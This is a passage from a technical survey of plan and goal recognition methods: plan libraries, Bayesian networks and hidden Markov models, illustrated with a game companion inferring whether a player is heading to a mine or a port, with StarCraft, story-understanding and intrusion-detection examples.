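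An observer can infer unseen actions from a later action that depends on them. If the observer sees an intruder gain full control and deface a web page, but sees no scan or break-in, at least one of each must have happened unseen. The observer can also infer actions from their effects. Missing log files imply that somebody deleted them, and their absence is often harder to hide than the deletion itself.

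The recogniser fills gaps in the observations with hypothetical actions and keeps every sequence consistent with both the observations and the plan library. Geib and Goldman limit the number of hidden actions to keep the search finite. In their example, the observer sees a break-in and then deleted logs, and the limit is three hidden actions. Nine sequences fit. One adds only the scan and the clean-up that the observations require, four also add a second scan, two add a step that belongs only to theft, and two add a step that belongs only to vandalism. Theft and vandalism come out equally likely.

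In the bridge example, an observer that sees a player cross the bridge can infer that the player walked north, even if it didn't see the walk. But when actions can be hidden, not seeing an action is weaker evidence that it didn't happen. An operator who isn't seen starting the oxygen generator probably doesn't want oxygen, unless the observer could have missed that action.

Abandoned goals cause a different problem. The basic model assumes that the actor adopts goals at the start and keeps them, so if a player gives up on the mine, "dig" stays in the pending set permanently. The patent document *Recognition plan/goal abandonment* points out that a recogniser that cannot detect this accumulates open plans that the actor will never finish, and keeps searching for ways to complete them. Geib and Goldman (2003), in *Recognizing Plan/Goal Abandonment*, treat abandonment as a problem of revising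 the probabilistic model.

A recogniser can infer that a player has abandoned a plan when the plan's pending actions stop appearing. Suppose that digging is one of two equally likely pending actions every time the player acts. If the player still wants the mine, the chance of doing something else five times running is (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03. Once this probability falls below a chosen threshold, the recogniser can declare the plan abandoned and remove its actions from the pending set. In the bridge example, it could then detect that the player had changed goals, but only several actions after the change, when the companion had already been waiting at the mine for some time.

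### Why explanations multiply

PHATT considers every explanation, and there can be a great many. Each new action might continue any of the plans under way or begin another, and PHATT copies the whole explanation for each possibility. Plans that start alike add to the number of explanations. Geib notes in *Using Lexicalized Grammars and Headedness for Approximate Plan Recognition* that almost any attack on a computer network begins with reconnaissance, so observing it reveals little about the attacker's goal. If three kinds of attack begin with a scan, and an observer sees five scans that could each begin a separate attack, there are already 3⁵ = 243 ways to assign kinds of attack to the scans.

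Unordered steps increase the number of possible explanations, because several steps are pending at once and the next action may belong to any of them. Repeated goals also increase it. If the player in the bridge example could make two trips to the port, the walk north could be part of a trip over the bridge and the walk east part of a second trip by road.

### What faster recognisers give up

Most successors to PHATT save time by storing less of each explanation or by postponing part of the work. YAPPR (Yet Another Probabilistic Plan Recognizer), which Geib and colleagues introduced in 2008, keeps only the *frontier* of each plan, meaning the steps still to come. It can discard the tree above the frontier because new actions attach only at the frontier. YAPPR can still identify the actor's goals, but to determine which method the actor used, it has to rebuild the full plans from a log of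 the rules it applied. With many explanations, rebuilding them could cancel out the time saved.

Geib and colleagues tested YAPPR and PHATT on artificial libraries with 100 goals and plans of nine actions. When each group of steps had a fixed order, YAPPR took 7.4 milliseconds on average and PHATT took 40.7. When only the last step of each group had a fixed place, the times rose to 20 and 193 milliseconds. With no ordering at all, YAPPR needed almost 16 seconds, and PHATT had not finished after several minutes. Both systems have to process the same number of explanations, so YAPPR's advantage comes from processing each one faster.

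DOPLAR, the Decision-Oriented Plan Recognizer of Froduald Kabanza and colleagues, reduces the number of explanations it explores. It calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability of each goal and uses them to decide which explanations to skip. The tradeoff is that it is incomplete and returns only the probabilities of goals, not plans.

ELEXIR, the system in Geib's paper on lexicalised grammars, delays committing to a plan. Geib borrows the linguistic idea of a *head*, the word that determines what kind of phrase it belongs to, as a noun does in a noun phrase. The designer chooses a head action for every plan and attaches the plan's structure to it. Threatening the teller, for example, is the head of a bank robbery. ELEXIR builds only the structure attached to the actions seen so far, so it doesn't fill its memory with plans the actor may never have had.

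But it also can't identify a plan until the head appears. If someone picks up a bag, picks up a gun and walks into a bank, ELEXIR can only explain these as three unrelated actions, each done for its own sake. Geib's remedy is to add a robbery to the explanation tentatively and check whether this makes it more probable. It does, because a robbery, though unlikely, is more probable than three unlikely actions happening together by chance. In the bridge example, if a designer made digging the head of the mine plan, the companion could infer little until the player reached the mine, unless it used this test.

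SBR, the recogniser that Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka applied to robot football, lays out all the possible plans in a single graph before the actor starts. Each observation puts a time stamp on the matching points of the graph. The observer can then find the actor's current place in a plan almost immediately, though later actions may contradict the result. To get a consistent history, SBR has to search the graph again. The basic version cannot follow an actor who leaves one plan and later returns to it, but a 2007 extension can. The graph can also become very large. Mirsky and Gal left SBR out of their tests because their library would have needed 2²⁴ rules (about 17 million) in SBR's format.

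Mirsky and Gal's system, *SLIM*, is a compromise between SBR and PHATT. When a cook takes out eggs, the next step is to find a whisk whichever cake the cook has in mind, but PHATT keeps a separate explanation for each cake. SLIM builds only a fragment one level deep, joins it to other fragments as more actions arrive, and connects the result to a goal only when someone asks, so it does not identify the goal immediately. In their tests, finding goals for the 100 most probable hypotheses added no significant time, but finding them for all the hypotheses, sometimes more than 10,000, took a lot of time.

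Massardi, Gravel and Beaudry (2019), in *Error-Tolerant Anytime Approach to Plan Recognition Using a Particle Filter*, stop trying to list the explanations. Their program simulates 500 actors, each with a goal and a partly developed plan drawn at random from the library. Every simulated actor predicts its next action. When the real action arrives, the program removes the actors that predicted something else and replaces them with copies of the ones that were right. The probability of a goal is the share of surviving actors that have it. The number of simulated actors never grows, so neither does the time for each observation. These are the average running times in seconds, on libraries with five goals:

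| Actions observed | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHATT | 0.25 | 0.57 | 1.23 | 2.58 | 9.88 |
| SLIM | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 1.28 | 4.60 |
| Particle filter | 0.011 | 0.027 | 0.043 | 0.059 | 0.075 |

Massardi and colleagues wrote their particle filter in C++ and ran PHATT and SLIM in Python, which is usually much slower, so the ratios exaggerate the particle filter's advantage. The growth in running time is better evidence. From the seventh action to the ninth, the particle filter's time rises by about a quarter, while the other two programs' times more than triple.

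A random sample can miss the true plan, but with 500 simulated actors and perfect observations the program nearly always identified the right goal once it had seen about 30 per cent of the plan. Its accuracy was within one percentage point of PHATT's and SLIM's. With 50 simulated actors, its accuracy was only about 60 per cent. The program can also allow for missing, wrong or extraneous observations, because each simulated actor can produce a faulty observation. With errors in 30 per cent of the observations, it still identified the right goal about 70 per cent of the time.

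### A common format for comparing recognisers

Researchers had generally tested each new recogniser against one older one, using libraries in their own formats. *Comparing Plan Recognition Algorithms through Standard Libraries* (Mirsky, Galun and colleagues, 2018) presented a common format that both PHATT and SBR could read, and compared the two on artificial libraries that varied in depth and in the number of goals, basic actions and alternatives.

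SBR was at least ten times faster than PHATT in every setting. Most of its running time went to building the graph beforehand, and it handled observations at about the same speed whatever the library looked like. PHATT created more nodes than SBR because it keeps copying its trees, although the researchers had expected SBR's graph to use more memory than PHATT's explanations. A deeper library slowed both systems more than any other change did, because PHATT then has longer branches to attach and SBR has a larger graph to search.

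These tests made little use of PHATT's ability to explain interleaved plans, which requires extra computation. Such explanations appeared in only two of 800 runs, and each time PHATT found one explanation that SBR missed. The difference was much larger with a library for TinkerPlots, a program that teaches statistics to schoolchildren. The library's rules are recursive, so plans can be of any length. After four observed actions, SBR returned two explanations and PHATT returned 6,000. SBR can return only the plans that it laid out in advance, so comparing running times on this library is nearly meaningless. It is also unclear whether a teacher would find 6,000 explanations more useful than two.

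The journal version, *Comparing Plan Recognition Algorithms Through Standard Plan Libraries* (Mirsky, Galun and colleagues, 2022), says more cautiously that SBR is "usually" better in time and space. It also describes an improved PHATT that uses ideas from SBR and outperformed both SBR and the original PHATT. More recent work on hierarchical plans, covered in the section on recognition by planning, gives the rules to a planner instead of a parser.

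### Ganks and the problem of coverage

In *Probabilistic Planning-Based Approach*, a lesson from an Educative online course, Seif El-Nasr and colleagues argue that writing plan libraries by hand is infeasible for current games. Their example is a *gank* in Dota, a game in which two teams fight over a map. Several players may go together to kill an enemy player, or approach from different sides and trap the enemy between them. A library would need every sequence of actions that amounts to a gank, for every placement of teammates and enemies. They also object that the method takes each sequence of actions to mean one goal, whereas players switch goals, pursue several at once and take poor routes.

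The earliest recognisers assumed a single goal, but PHATT and its successors allow several goals and, with Geib and Goldman's extension, abandoned ones. Poor routes to a goal are a more serious difficulty. A player who wanders towards the enemy by way of the shop is still attempting a gank, but if no stored plan includes the shop, the recogniser has to explain that visit separately.

A program can learn a plan library from examples, so people don't have to write it by hand. *Learning Combinatory Categorial Grammars for Plan Recognition* (Geib and Kantharaju, 2018) presents LEXlearn, which learns grammars for ELEXIR from action sequences, each labelled with a goal. It starts with only the names of the actions and the objects they involve. Given a truck that loads a package, drives and unloads, LEXlearn tries several roles for each action. Driving, for instance, might be the head of a delivery,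 with loading before it and unloading after. LEXlearn raises the probability of roles that help explain the examples and drops roles whose probability falls below 0.0625. The rules contain variables for packages and places, so one rule covers deliveries of any package to any destination. Variables would also shorten a library of ganks, which wouldn't need a new rule for every position on the map.

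Geib and Kantharaju tested LEXlearn in five domains, including planetary rovers, deliveries and disaster relief, and randomly deleted up to a quarter of the actions. Accuracy fell in most domains as deletions increased. On average, the correct goal became and remained the most probable only after 57 per cent of the actions for the rovers, 82 to 87 per cent in three other domains, and 94 per cent in disaster relief. The plans were short, so one extra action changes these figures a lot, and ELEXIR cannot recognise a goal before the head appears. Still, a companion that recognises the player's goal so near the end of a plan has little time to help.

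The tests were also easier than a game would be. In two domains the researchers used plans of at most six actions and copied each one fifty times, so most of the test plans had probably appeared in training. Every training example was one complete plan for one goal, and LEXlearn could not yet learn plans with unordered steps. Recordings of Dota matches aren't divided into separate plans for each goal, and a gank involves several actors at once.

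Learning therefore replaces writing plans with collecting and labelling examples, and a team can still invent a gank that nobody has recorded. YAPPR would return an explanation even then, because its designers can add rules that let any action be a goal in itself, but the explanation would be that each player walked to a different part of the map just to walk there.

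## Bayesian networks

Using the plan library, the observer became certain of an unlikely explanation because it was the only one that covered all three of the player's actions. A Bayesian network represents the goal and the actions as separate variables instead of storing whole plans, and attaches probabilities to the links between them. An action that fits a goal poorly therefore makes that goal less probable without ruling it out.

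### Nodes, parents and tables

Each *node* in the network is a variable, such as the player's goal or the direction of a walk. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly influences the second, and the first is called a *parent* of the second. The arrows may not form a loop. Every node has a *probability table*, which gives the probability of each of the node's values for each combination of its parents' values. If a node has no parents, its table contains only prior probabilities.

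Missing arrows also carry information. Han and Pereira, in *Context-dependent Incremental Decision Making scrutinizing the Intentions of Others*, give the standard *conditional independence* condition, which is that a variable, given its parents, is independent of every variable that does not descend from it. For example, buying a rope and walking north tend to go together because both are more common among players heading for the mine. But if the observer already knew the goal, and the goal were the only parent of both actions, knowing that the player bought a rope would not help predict the walk.

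The probability of any complete set of values is then a product with one entry from each table:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ).

Twenty yes-or-no variables have about a million combinations of values, and without any independence among the variables, the observer would need a probability for nearly every combination. A Bayesian network in which no node has more than three parents needs only twenty tables of at most eight rows each.

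### The bridge example with one fixed goal

The simplest network for the bridge example has four nodes. The goal is the parent of the purchase, the first walk and the second walk, and there are no other arrows. Both walks use the same table, filled with the stipulated likelihoods. The observer multiplies as before:

| After observing | Product for the mine | Product for the port | Probability of the mine |
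|---|---|---|---|
| Rope | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.75 |
| North | 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.84 |
| East | 0.27 × 0.1 = 0.027 | 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 | 0.52 |

The plan library put the mine at 1 after the same three actions. Here the companion character might as well toss a coin.

If the player had walked east first and then north, the probability of the mine would have fallen from 0.75 to 0.38 and then risen to the same final value, 0.52, because the order of the factors doesn't change their product. A person watching would treat the two cases differently. A player who walks north until the bridge is in view and then turns back has probably seen something, but the closed bridge can't explain why a player who starts east then turns north, because the bridge was never in view before the turn.

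A designer can fix this by adding a node for whether the player has seen the closed bridge and making it a second parent of the next walk. Suppose a port-bound player who has seen the bridge walks east with probability 0.9. The last product for the port becomes 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, and the probability of the mine falls to 0.027 / 0.072, or 0.38. If the player goes east first, the old figure still applies and the probability of the mine is 0.52, so order now matters. Rowe and Lester proposed networks of this general kind for interactive stories, with variables for what the player knows about the plot and the setting. But the designer has to anticipate the bridge, just as someone writing a plan library has to anticipate the detour.

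### Building a network for each case

Eugene Charniak and Robert Goldman faced this problem on a larger scale. They wanted a program to understand stories, which requires it to infer the characters' plans, and a story can mention any number of people, objects and errands. *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition* (1991) therefore describes a model that keeps facts about the world in a separate knowledge base, written in logic, and uses rules to construct a network from it. The program then evaluates the network to find the most probable plans. Albrecht and Stone describe the knowledge base in Charniak and Goldman's 1993 paper as a plan library whose actions break down into smaller actions, so a Bayesian network can be used to reason with a plan library as well as to replace one.

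*Dynamic Construction of Belief Networks* (Goldman and Charniak, 2013; first appeared in 1990) explains how to build only the relevant part of networks it calls "theoretically infinite". The program, Wimp3, reads a story one word at a time and adds each word as evidence at the bottom of the network. Rules add nodes above it for the things the word might refer to, and the program evaluates the part of the network that the new nodes could affect. Hypotheses that are still plausible trigger more rules, which add the plans those hypotheses might belong to.

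Given "Jack went to the liquor-store", for example, Wimp3 adds a node for a liquor store and, once that node proves plausible, adds a plan to buy liquor there. "Went" can also mean "died", but the grammar of the sentence excludes that meaning, so the program never adds explanations for Jack's death. Wimp3 can also accept an overwhelmingly likely conclusion as true to simplify later calculations. Goldman and Charniak admit that they had not thoroughly worked out when to do this, and a program that does it too early can't easily recover if the story later contradicts the conclusion.

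A node in such a network can gain parents at any time, so nobody can write its table in advance. The rules say how to combine influences instead. One common method, *noisy-or*, gives each cause its own chance of producing the effect and assumes that the effect fails to occur only if every cause fails:

P(effect) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − pᵢ),

where the product runs over the causes that are present. If a player has errands at both the mine and the port, the probability of buying a rope is 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68. For ten possible errands a full table would need 1,024 rows, while noisy-or needs ten numbers. It can't represent errands that interfere with each other, such as a player who has money for only one of them.

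The program also needs a way to find candidate plans, since getting a rope could be part of many. *A Probabilistic Analysis of Marker-Passing Techniques for Plan-Recognition* (Carroll and Charniak 2013, first published in 1991) describes a method that spreads marks from each observation through a web of related concepts. When marks from two observations meet, the path between them suggests an explanation, as a knob and a hinge suggest a door. Earlier systems of this type found far more bad paths than good ones. Carroll and Charniak calculate an upper bound on a path's probability during the search and abandon the path if the bound is too low. They report raising the ratio of good to bad paths above 90 per cent. The program therefore avoids building and evaluating a network for every path. This matters because exact evaluation is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast for all networks.

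Even when the network contains the right plan, the same fact can deserve more weight in a story than in real life. Charniak and Goldman (2013), in *Plan Recognition in Stories and in Life*, a paper from 1989, consider a story that mentions a death and a rope in a closet. Readers suspect a hanging, although a rope in a real closet would mean very little. The network has a node for whether this rope is the one the suspected plan would use. When the prior of that node equals the prior probability that an arbitrary object is a rope, seeing the rope doubles the probability that the plan involved one, and a higher prior strengthens the inference. Storytellers mostly mention things that matter, so the prior should be higher for stories.

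Games have both kinds of evidence. A rope the player buys is more like a rope in a story, while a rope lying in a room the player happens to cross is more like one in a real closet. An observer that records both as "near a rope" will infer too little from the purchase or too much from the walk through the room.

### Networks from plans and from fragments

Charniak and Goldman's program builds its network upwards from the evidence, while Huber, Durfee and Wellman (1994), in *The Automated Mapping of Plans for Plan Recognition*, build theirs downwards from the plans before any observations arrive. Their method is meant for teammates that cannot talk to each other but have similar training, so an agent can use its own plans as a model of its partner's. Their example is a pair of military scouts, one of which moves while the other watches from cover.

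Their method creates a node for each goal and, below it, a node for each action in the plan. Arrows between successive actions represent their order. Other nodes represent the circumstances in which the plan applies, such as an enemy nearby. There are also nodes for the evidence for each action, because some actions are easier to observe than others. A scout might mistake its partner's direction of travel but is less likely to miss the partner entering a wood. Where the plan offers alternatives, an arrow between them makes one less probable as the other becomes more probable. A scout that sees its partner moving towards some trees can then infer that the partner is about to take cover.

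This approach reuses the plans an agent can already carry out, so a second set doesn't have to be written for recognition. However, it doesn't supply the probabilities, and it can't translate plans with loops.

Han and Pereira assemble the network from small fragments as actions are observed. Their networks have three layers, with causes at the top, intentions in the middle and actions at the bottom. One kind of fragment links an intention to an action, and the other links an intention to its possible causes. Noisy-or combines the fragments that share a node. An expert can write or correct a fragment without seeing the whole network.

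In one example, an assistant watches an elderly man searching his living room. He may want a book, a drink, the remote control or the light switch. The possible causes are whether he is thirsty, whether he likes reading or watching television, and whether the light and the television are on. If he then opens the fridge, the assistant adds food as a possible intention and hunger as its cause.

Han and Pereira put causes in the network because people have reasons for dropping an intention. They criticise earlier recognisers for fixing the prior of each intention regardless of the situation, and for treating intentions as independent when one may support or exclude another. In the bridge example, a cause node for "the short road is open" would let the observer lower the probability of crossing the bridge as soon as the player sees that the road is shut. Geib and Goldman's test for abandoned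 plans, by contrast, needs several actions that don't fit. Han and Pereira tested their method on records of Linux commands and on strategies for the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. They found that information about context improved recognition. Their method assumes that the observer sees every action correctly.

### Repeating the network at each step

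A *dynamic Bayesian network* contains a copy of the same small graph for each time step, with arrows from one copy to the next. An arrow from each action to the following one makes order matter, and an arrow from the goal at one step to the goal at the next allows the goal to change. The observer can summarise the whole history as a probability distribution over the current values of the variables, and update it with each new observation. A hidden Markov model is a dynamic Bayesian network with a single hidden variable at each step.

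Albrecht, Zukerman and Nicholson (1998), in *Bayesian Models for Keyhole Plan Recognition in an Adventure Game*, applied such networks to a multi-player adventure game with thousands of possible actions and locations. The goal to be recognised was the player's current quest. They estimated the probability tables from records of play and compared several ways of linking quests, actions and locations, testing how well each network predicted the player's quest, next action and next location. Simplified versions of the best networks ran faster and predicted quests about as accurately, which suggests that much of the detail about individual actions was unnecessary for identifying the quest.

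The summary can become enormous because it has to cover every combination of the hidden variables. *Probabilistic State-Dependent Grammars for Plan Recognition* (Pynadath and Wellman, 2013; first published in 2000) models drivers on a three-lane highway. The model has 15 features, including the speeds of other cars and the driver's preferred speed, intended exit and aggressiveness, which the observer can't see. It also has plans several levels deep, since driving may include overtaking, which includes a lane change, which includes waiting for a gap. A general dynamic network would have needed a summary with more than 10²⁵ entries.

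Their solution is a plan grammar like those in the previous section, except that the probability of each rule depends on the current state. The rule "Drive → Pass, Drive" means the driver overtakes and then goes on driving. It is more probable behind a slow car and less probable near the driver's exit. Once the driver chooses to overtake, another rule determines whether the driver passes on the left or the right, and each action changes the state on which the next choice depends.

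The grammar saves space by restricting how the levels of a plan affect each other. While a lane change is unfinished, the overtaking plan above it stays the same. When a step ends, the plan moves to its next step in a fixed way. A new choice depends only on the plan being expanded and the state at that moment. The observer can therefore keep separate probabilities for each level instead of one for every combination of levels. It can also ignore states that contradict what it sees, which leaves 18 out of roughly 6 × 10¹⁴ in the traffic example. By Pynadath and Wellman's formula, the storage grows with 18 states × 37 rules × 6 levels × 3 steps per rule, or about 12,000. Explaining the last action and predicting the next together took one second of computing time on a workstation of the period.

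In exchange for this efficiency, the model requires the steps of a plan to have a fixed order and can't represent two plans running at once. The observer can't use a direct statement about a plan, such as a driver in a convoy announcing a lane change by radio, without losing much of the efficiency. High-level plans can affect the state only through actions, so the designers had to add signalling as an action before the model could connect a turn indicator with an intended lane change.

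Pynadath and Wellman's model represents mistaken beliefs only partly. It leaves some probability of overtaking even when the driver has reached the right exit, which covers a driver who fails to notice it. But each choice of rule is made anew, so the model can represent a lapse of attention but not a lasting belief. It would need an extra hidden variable to represent a player who believes for the whole journey that the bridge is open.

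### Predicting an opponent's buildings in StarCraft

In the strategy game StarCraft, players gather resources, construct buildings and train armies, and each building makes others possible. The fog of war hides most of what the opponent has built. *A Bayesian Model for Plan Recognition in RTS Games applied to StarCraft* (Synnaeve and Bessière, 2011) infers the opponent's *build tree*, the set of buildings constructed so far, from the buildings a scout has seen and the elapsed game time.

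Their network is small. For a build tree *B*, a time *t* and a set of sightings *o*,

P(B | t, o) ∝ P(B) × P(t | B) × c(B, o).

The prior P(B) is the same for all build trees. P(t | B) is a bell curve, learned from recorded games, over the times when players typically have exactly those buildings. The last factor is 1 if the build tree includes every building the scout has seen, and 0 otherwise. A sighting eliminates all build trees without that building, and P(t | B) weights the rest by the time in the game. The network has no arrows between time steps and ignores the order of sightings. This matters less than in the bridge example because the rules of the game already determine much of the build order.

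Synnaeve and Bessière used 8,806 recorded games between highly skilled players, nine-tenths for learning and the rest for testing. They measured error as the number of buildings in either the predicted or the real build tree but not both, so predicting one building in place of another counts as two errors. When the program had every observation, its most probable build tree was off by 0.54 buildings on average. With 80 per cent of the observations missing, the error rose to only 1.13. Each inference took about a hundredth of a second.

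They also counted how many buildings ahead the program could predict with an error of at most one. The count was 1.2 using only the most probable build tree, and almost four when they averaged the error over all build trees, weighted by probability. The higher count is odd, because for the current build tree the weighted average gave a larger error than the single best guess (0.87 against 0.54). With 80 per cent of observations missing, both counts fell below one.

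The reconstruction results are impressive, but Synnaeve and Bessière tested only missing observations, which they call "noise", and not false ones. A single false sighting could give the true build tree a probability of zero. The program also considers only build trees based on those in its recorded games, between 261 and 810 for each of the three factions, so it has the same difficulty with a new strategy as a plan library.

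Two players with the same buildings may intend different attacks, so a build tree doesn't fully specify a goal. In a companion paper, *A Bayesian Model for Opening Prediction in RTS Games*, Synnaeve and Bessière predict the opponent's *opening*, or first strategy. *Inferring Strategies from Limited Reconnaissance in Real-time Strategy Games* (2012) gives "rush attack" and "strong economy" as typical categories of opening. The recorded games weren't labelled by opening, so Synnaeve and Bessière assigned the labels partly by hand-chosen features and partly with an algorithm that alternates between estimating the labels and the model. Errors in those labels would affect both training and testing.

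*Learning Macromanagement in StarCraft from Replays using Deep Learning* (2017) points out that predicting an opponent's strategy can be very useful to a StarCraft program but doesn't directly determine what the program should build.

### Explaining an inference

An observer with a Bayesian network can show which evidence led to its answer, because each observation makes a separate contribution. The *weight of evidence* that an observation *o* gives a goal *G* is the logarithm of a ratio of likelihoods:

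W(G : o) = log [P(o | G) / P(o | not G)].

A positive weight favours the goal and a negative weight counts against it. The turn east has a weight of log(0.5 / 0.1), or 1.61 in natural logarithms, for the port and −1.61 for the mine. In the simplest network the weights add up, so the observer can show how much each observation contributed to its conclusion. For the mine, the rope contributes 1.10, the walk north 0.59 and the turn east −1.61, which gives a total of 0.08. Because the goals started out equally likely, the odds on the mine are e^0.08, or 1.08 to 1, which matches the earlier probability of 0.52.

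With more than two goals, "not *G*" covers several alternatives, and its likelihood is the average of theirs, weighted by their probabilities. How strongly an observation supports *G* therefore depends on the other goals on the list and their probabilities. Walking east is strong evidence for the port if the only alternative is the mine, but much weaker if the list also includes a farm on the eastern road.

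*Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues, 2024) begins with two studies of how people explain inferences about other people's goals. In the first, participants watched clips of a player in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes to storage locations. Each clip stopped before the player had finished, and participants rated how likely each possible goal was and explained their ratings. The 18 clips included efficient players, players who took detours and players who got stuck. The second study collected explanations from StarCraft experts. Alshehri and colleagues sorted 864 explanations from the two games into 11 concepts.

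The central concept was the *observational marker*, the observation that best supports the conclusion. The program selects the observation with the highest weight of evidence as the marker and uses it to answer "why" and "why not" questions. For example, a companion asked why it inferred that the player wants the port would cite only the walk east. The program needs only likelihoods, so it also works with recognisers that aren't Bayesian networks.

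Alshehri and colleagues evaluated the program in three studies with people. Its explanations matched human ones in more than 73 per cent of Sokoban scenarios. In another Sokoban study, participants judged that it explained the recogniser's output better than the baselines did. It also outperformed the baselines in a third study, in which participants used the explanations to help detect illegal fishing.

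These results support choosing a single strong observation as an explanation, though they don't guarantee that the explanation is right about the actor. "Because the player walked east" correctly describes how the simplest network reached its answer, but it leaves out the actual reason if the player turned back because the bridge was shut.

### Where the networks fail

The probabilities in the tables are often guesses. Charniak and Goldman wanted to collect statistics but had "no idea how to go about doing this". Huber and colleagues suggest using personal judgement, counting how often an action appears in the plans for each goal, or observing agents at work. If none of these is possible, they suggest making all the alternatives equally likely. Small errors can matter when the evidence is balanced. If the designer of the bridge network had set the probability that a mine-bound player buys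 a rope to 0.5 instead of 0.6, the final probability of the mine would be 0.47, and the companion would go to the port. Learning the tables from records avoids guesswork, but a table learned from expert StarCraft players may be wrong for beginners.

The variables are also *propositional*: each stands for a single fixed statement, such as "this player is going to the mine". A second player or mine needs new nodes and tables, even if it is identical to the first. Charniak and Goldman's rules contain variables that can refer to any person or shop, so one rule can create as many nodes as a story requires. Huber and colleagues' translation can't handle plans that contain such variables. Markov logic networks, which attach weights to general logical statements, are another response to this limitation.

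Long observation sequences cause a third difficulty. Every observation adds nodes to an ordinary network, and Pynadath and Wellman note that watching traffic for minutes or hours would eventually make the network too large to evaluate. A dynamic network avoids this growth but has to update a distribution over all the hidden variables at every step. Even in their grammar, computing time rises with the square of the number of combinations of hidden values. Adding four yes-or-no beliefs about the map, such as whether the driver thinks a certain bridge is open, would multiply the 18 combinations by 16 and the computing time by about 256, so an update that took one second would take more than four minutes.

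## Hidden Markov models

Dynamic Bayesian networks slow down as the number of hidden variables grows. A hidden Markov model (HMM) has only one hidden variable, the *hidden state*. In goal recognition, this is usually the actor's current goal or phase of activity, such as gathering, fighting or heading home. The hidden state can change from one step to the next, whereas the goal in the simplest network for the bridge example stayed fixed.

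### States, transitions and emissions

To build an HMM, a designer lists the possible states and supplies the probability of starting in each. The *transition matrix* gives the probability of moving from each state to every other state, or staying in the same one, from one step to the next. The *emission probabilities* give the likelihood of each observation in each state. In the bridge example, the stipulated table already supplies the emission probabilities, so only the transition matrix is missing.

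*Sensor Data for Human Activity Recognition* (2020) sets out the model's two assumptions. The current state depends only on the state just before it (the *Markov assumption*), and each observation depends only on the current state. An actor's next step therefore depends only on its present goal or phase, not on how it got there. The model predicts the same behaviour for a player who has wanted the port all day and one who has just given up on the mine and now wants the port. The transition probabilities also stay constant, so a player is no more likely to drop a quest in its third hour than in its first minute.

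Some researchers build a separate HMM for each behaviour and choose the one that makes the whole observation sequence most probable. Sukthankar and Sycara did this in 2005 to recognise military operations that people acted out in the shooting game Unreal Tournament. As Gold points out in *Training Goal Recognition Online from Low-Level Inputs in an Action-Adventure Game* (2010), this method gives the whole sequence a single label, so it cannot follow a player who switches goals. An HMM whose hidden state is the goal can track such a switch.

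### The goal now and the goal earlier

*Filtering* means inferring the current goal from everything observed so far. An HMM does this with the *forward recursion*:

P(Gₜ = j | o₁, …, oₜ) ∝ P(oₜ | Gₜ = j) × Σᵢ P(Gₜ = j | Gₜ₋₁ = i) × P(Gₜ₋₁ = i | o₁, …, oₜ₋₁).

The sum adjusts the previous answer for a possible change of goal, and the factor in front of it accounts for the new observation. The observer can then discard the observation, as with any dynamic Bayesian network.

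Suppose the player in the bridge example has a 0.1 chance of switching goals between one action and the next. Given the rope, the probability of the mine is 0.75, as before. By the time the player acts again, it has fallen to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Multiplying by the likelihood of the walk north under each goal then gives 0.70 × 0.9 = 0.63 for the mine and 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15 for the port.

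| Observation | Probability of the mine just before | Just after |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a rope | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Walks north | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Walks east | 0.75 | 0.37 |

The network with one fixed goal ended at 0.52 and left the companion character undecided. The HMM sends it to the port.

*Smoothing* means inferring an earlier goal with the benefit of hindsight. The observer works backwards from the end of the sequence and calculates how well each possible goal at step *t* predicts what came later:

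βₜ(i) = Σⱼ P(Gₜ₊₁ = j | Gₜ = i) × P(oₜ₊₁ | Gₜ₊₁ = j) × βₜ₊₁(j),

with β equal to 1 at the last step. Multiplying βₜ by the filtered probability and rescaling gives the smoothed one. If the player wanted the mine while walking north, the chance of a walk east afterwards was 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14. If the player wanted the port, it was 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.46. Smoothing therefore lowers the probability of the mine at step two from 0.81 to 0.56.

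A companion that has to act at once can only filter, but one that can wait a few actions can use them to smooth its earlier estimate. Gold also suggests that a computer-controlled character could show surprise when the smoothed estimate contradicts the filtered one.

Both calculations concern one step at a time. The *Viterbi algorithm* instead finds the single most probable history of goals, and its answer can conflict with the filtered one. These are the probabilities of the possible histories in the bridge example:

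| History | Probability |
|---|---|
| The mine throughout | 0.35 |
| The port throughout | 0.32 |
| The mine at some point, but the port by the end | 0.31 |
| A switch of goal, but the mine at the end | 0.02 |

In the most probable history, the agent's goal is the mine throughout and the walk east is a mistake. The port is still the more probable current goal, because the histories in the second and third rows both end with it.

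The only explanation this model adds to those in the fixed-goal network is that the player changed goals, and this accounts for the whole drop from 0.52 to 0.37. The model still cannot represent the player discovering that the bridge is closed. Under the hypothesis that the goal was the port throughout, the walk north and the walk east are unrelated choices of road, each with probability 0.5, and the closed bridge affects neither. The order of the walks does now affect the result, and the mine would have finished at 0.50 if the player had walked east first and then north. However, this happens only because recent actions count for more than old ones, and it would happen even if there were no bridge.

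The result also depends on the switching probability, which was a guess. With no switching, the probability that the mine is the goal returns to 0.52. With a switching probability of 0.5, the observer uses only the latest action, and the probability drops to 0.17.

### Letting the situation affect the actor

In an *input-output* HMM, the transition and emission probabilities can depend on a known input, such as where the player is standing or what has just happened in the game. The model therefore doesn't have to assume that a player with a given goal behaves the same way everywhere. In the bridge example, the input could be whether the player can see the closed bridge. If a port-bound player who can see it walks east with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, the final probability of the mine falls to 0.25, and "the port throughout" becomes the most probable history, at 0.39. As with the Bayesian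 network, the designer has to think of the bridge beforehand.

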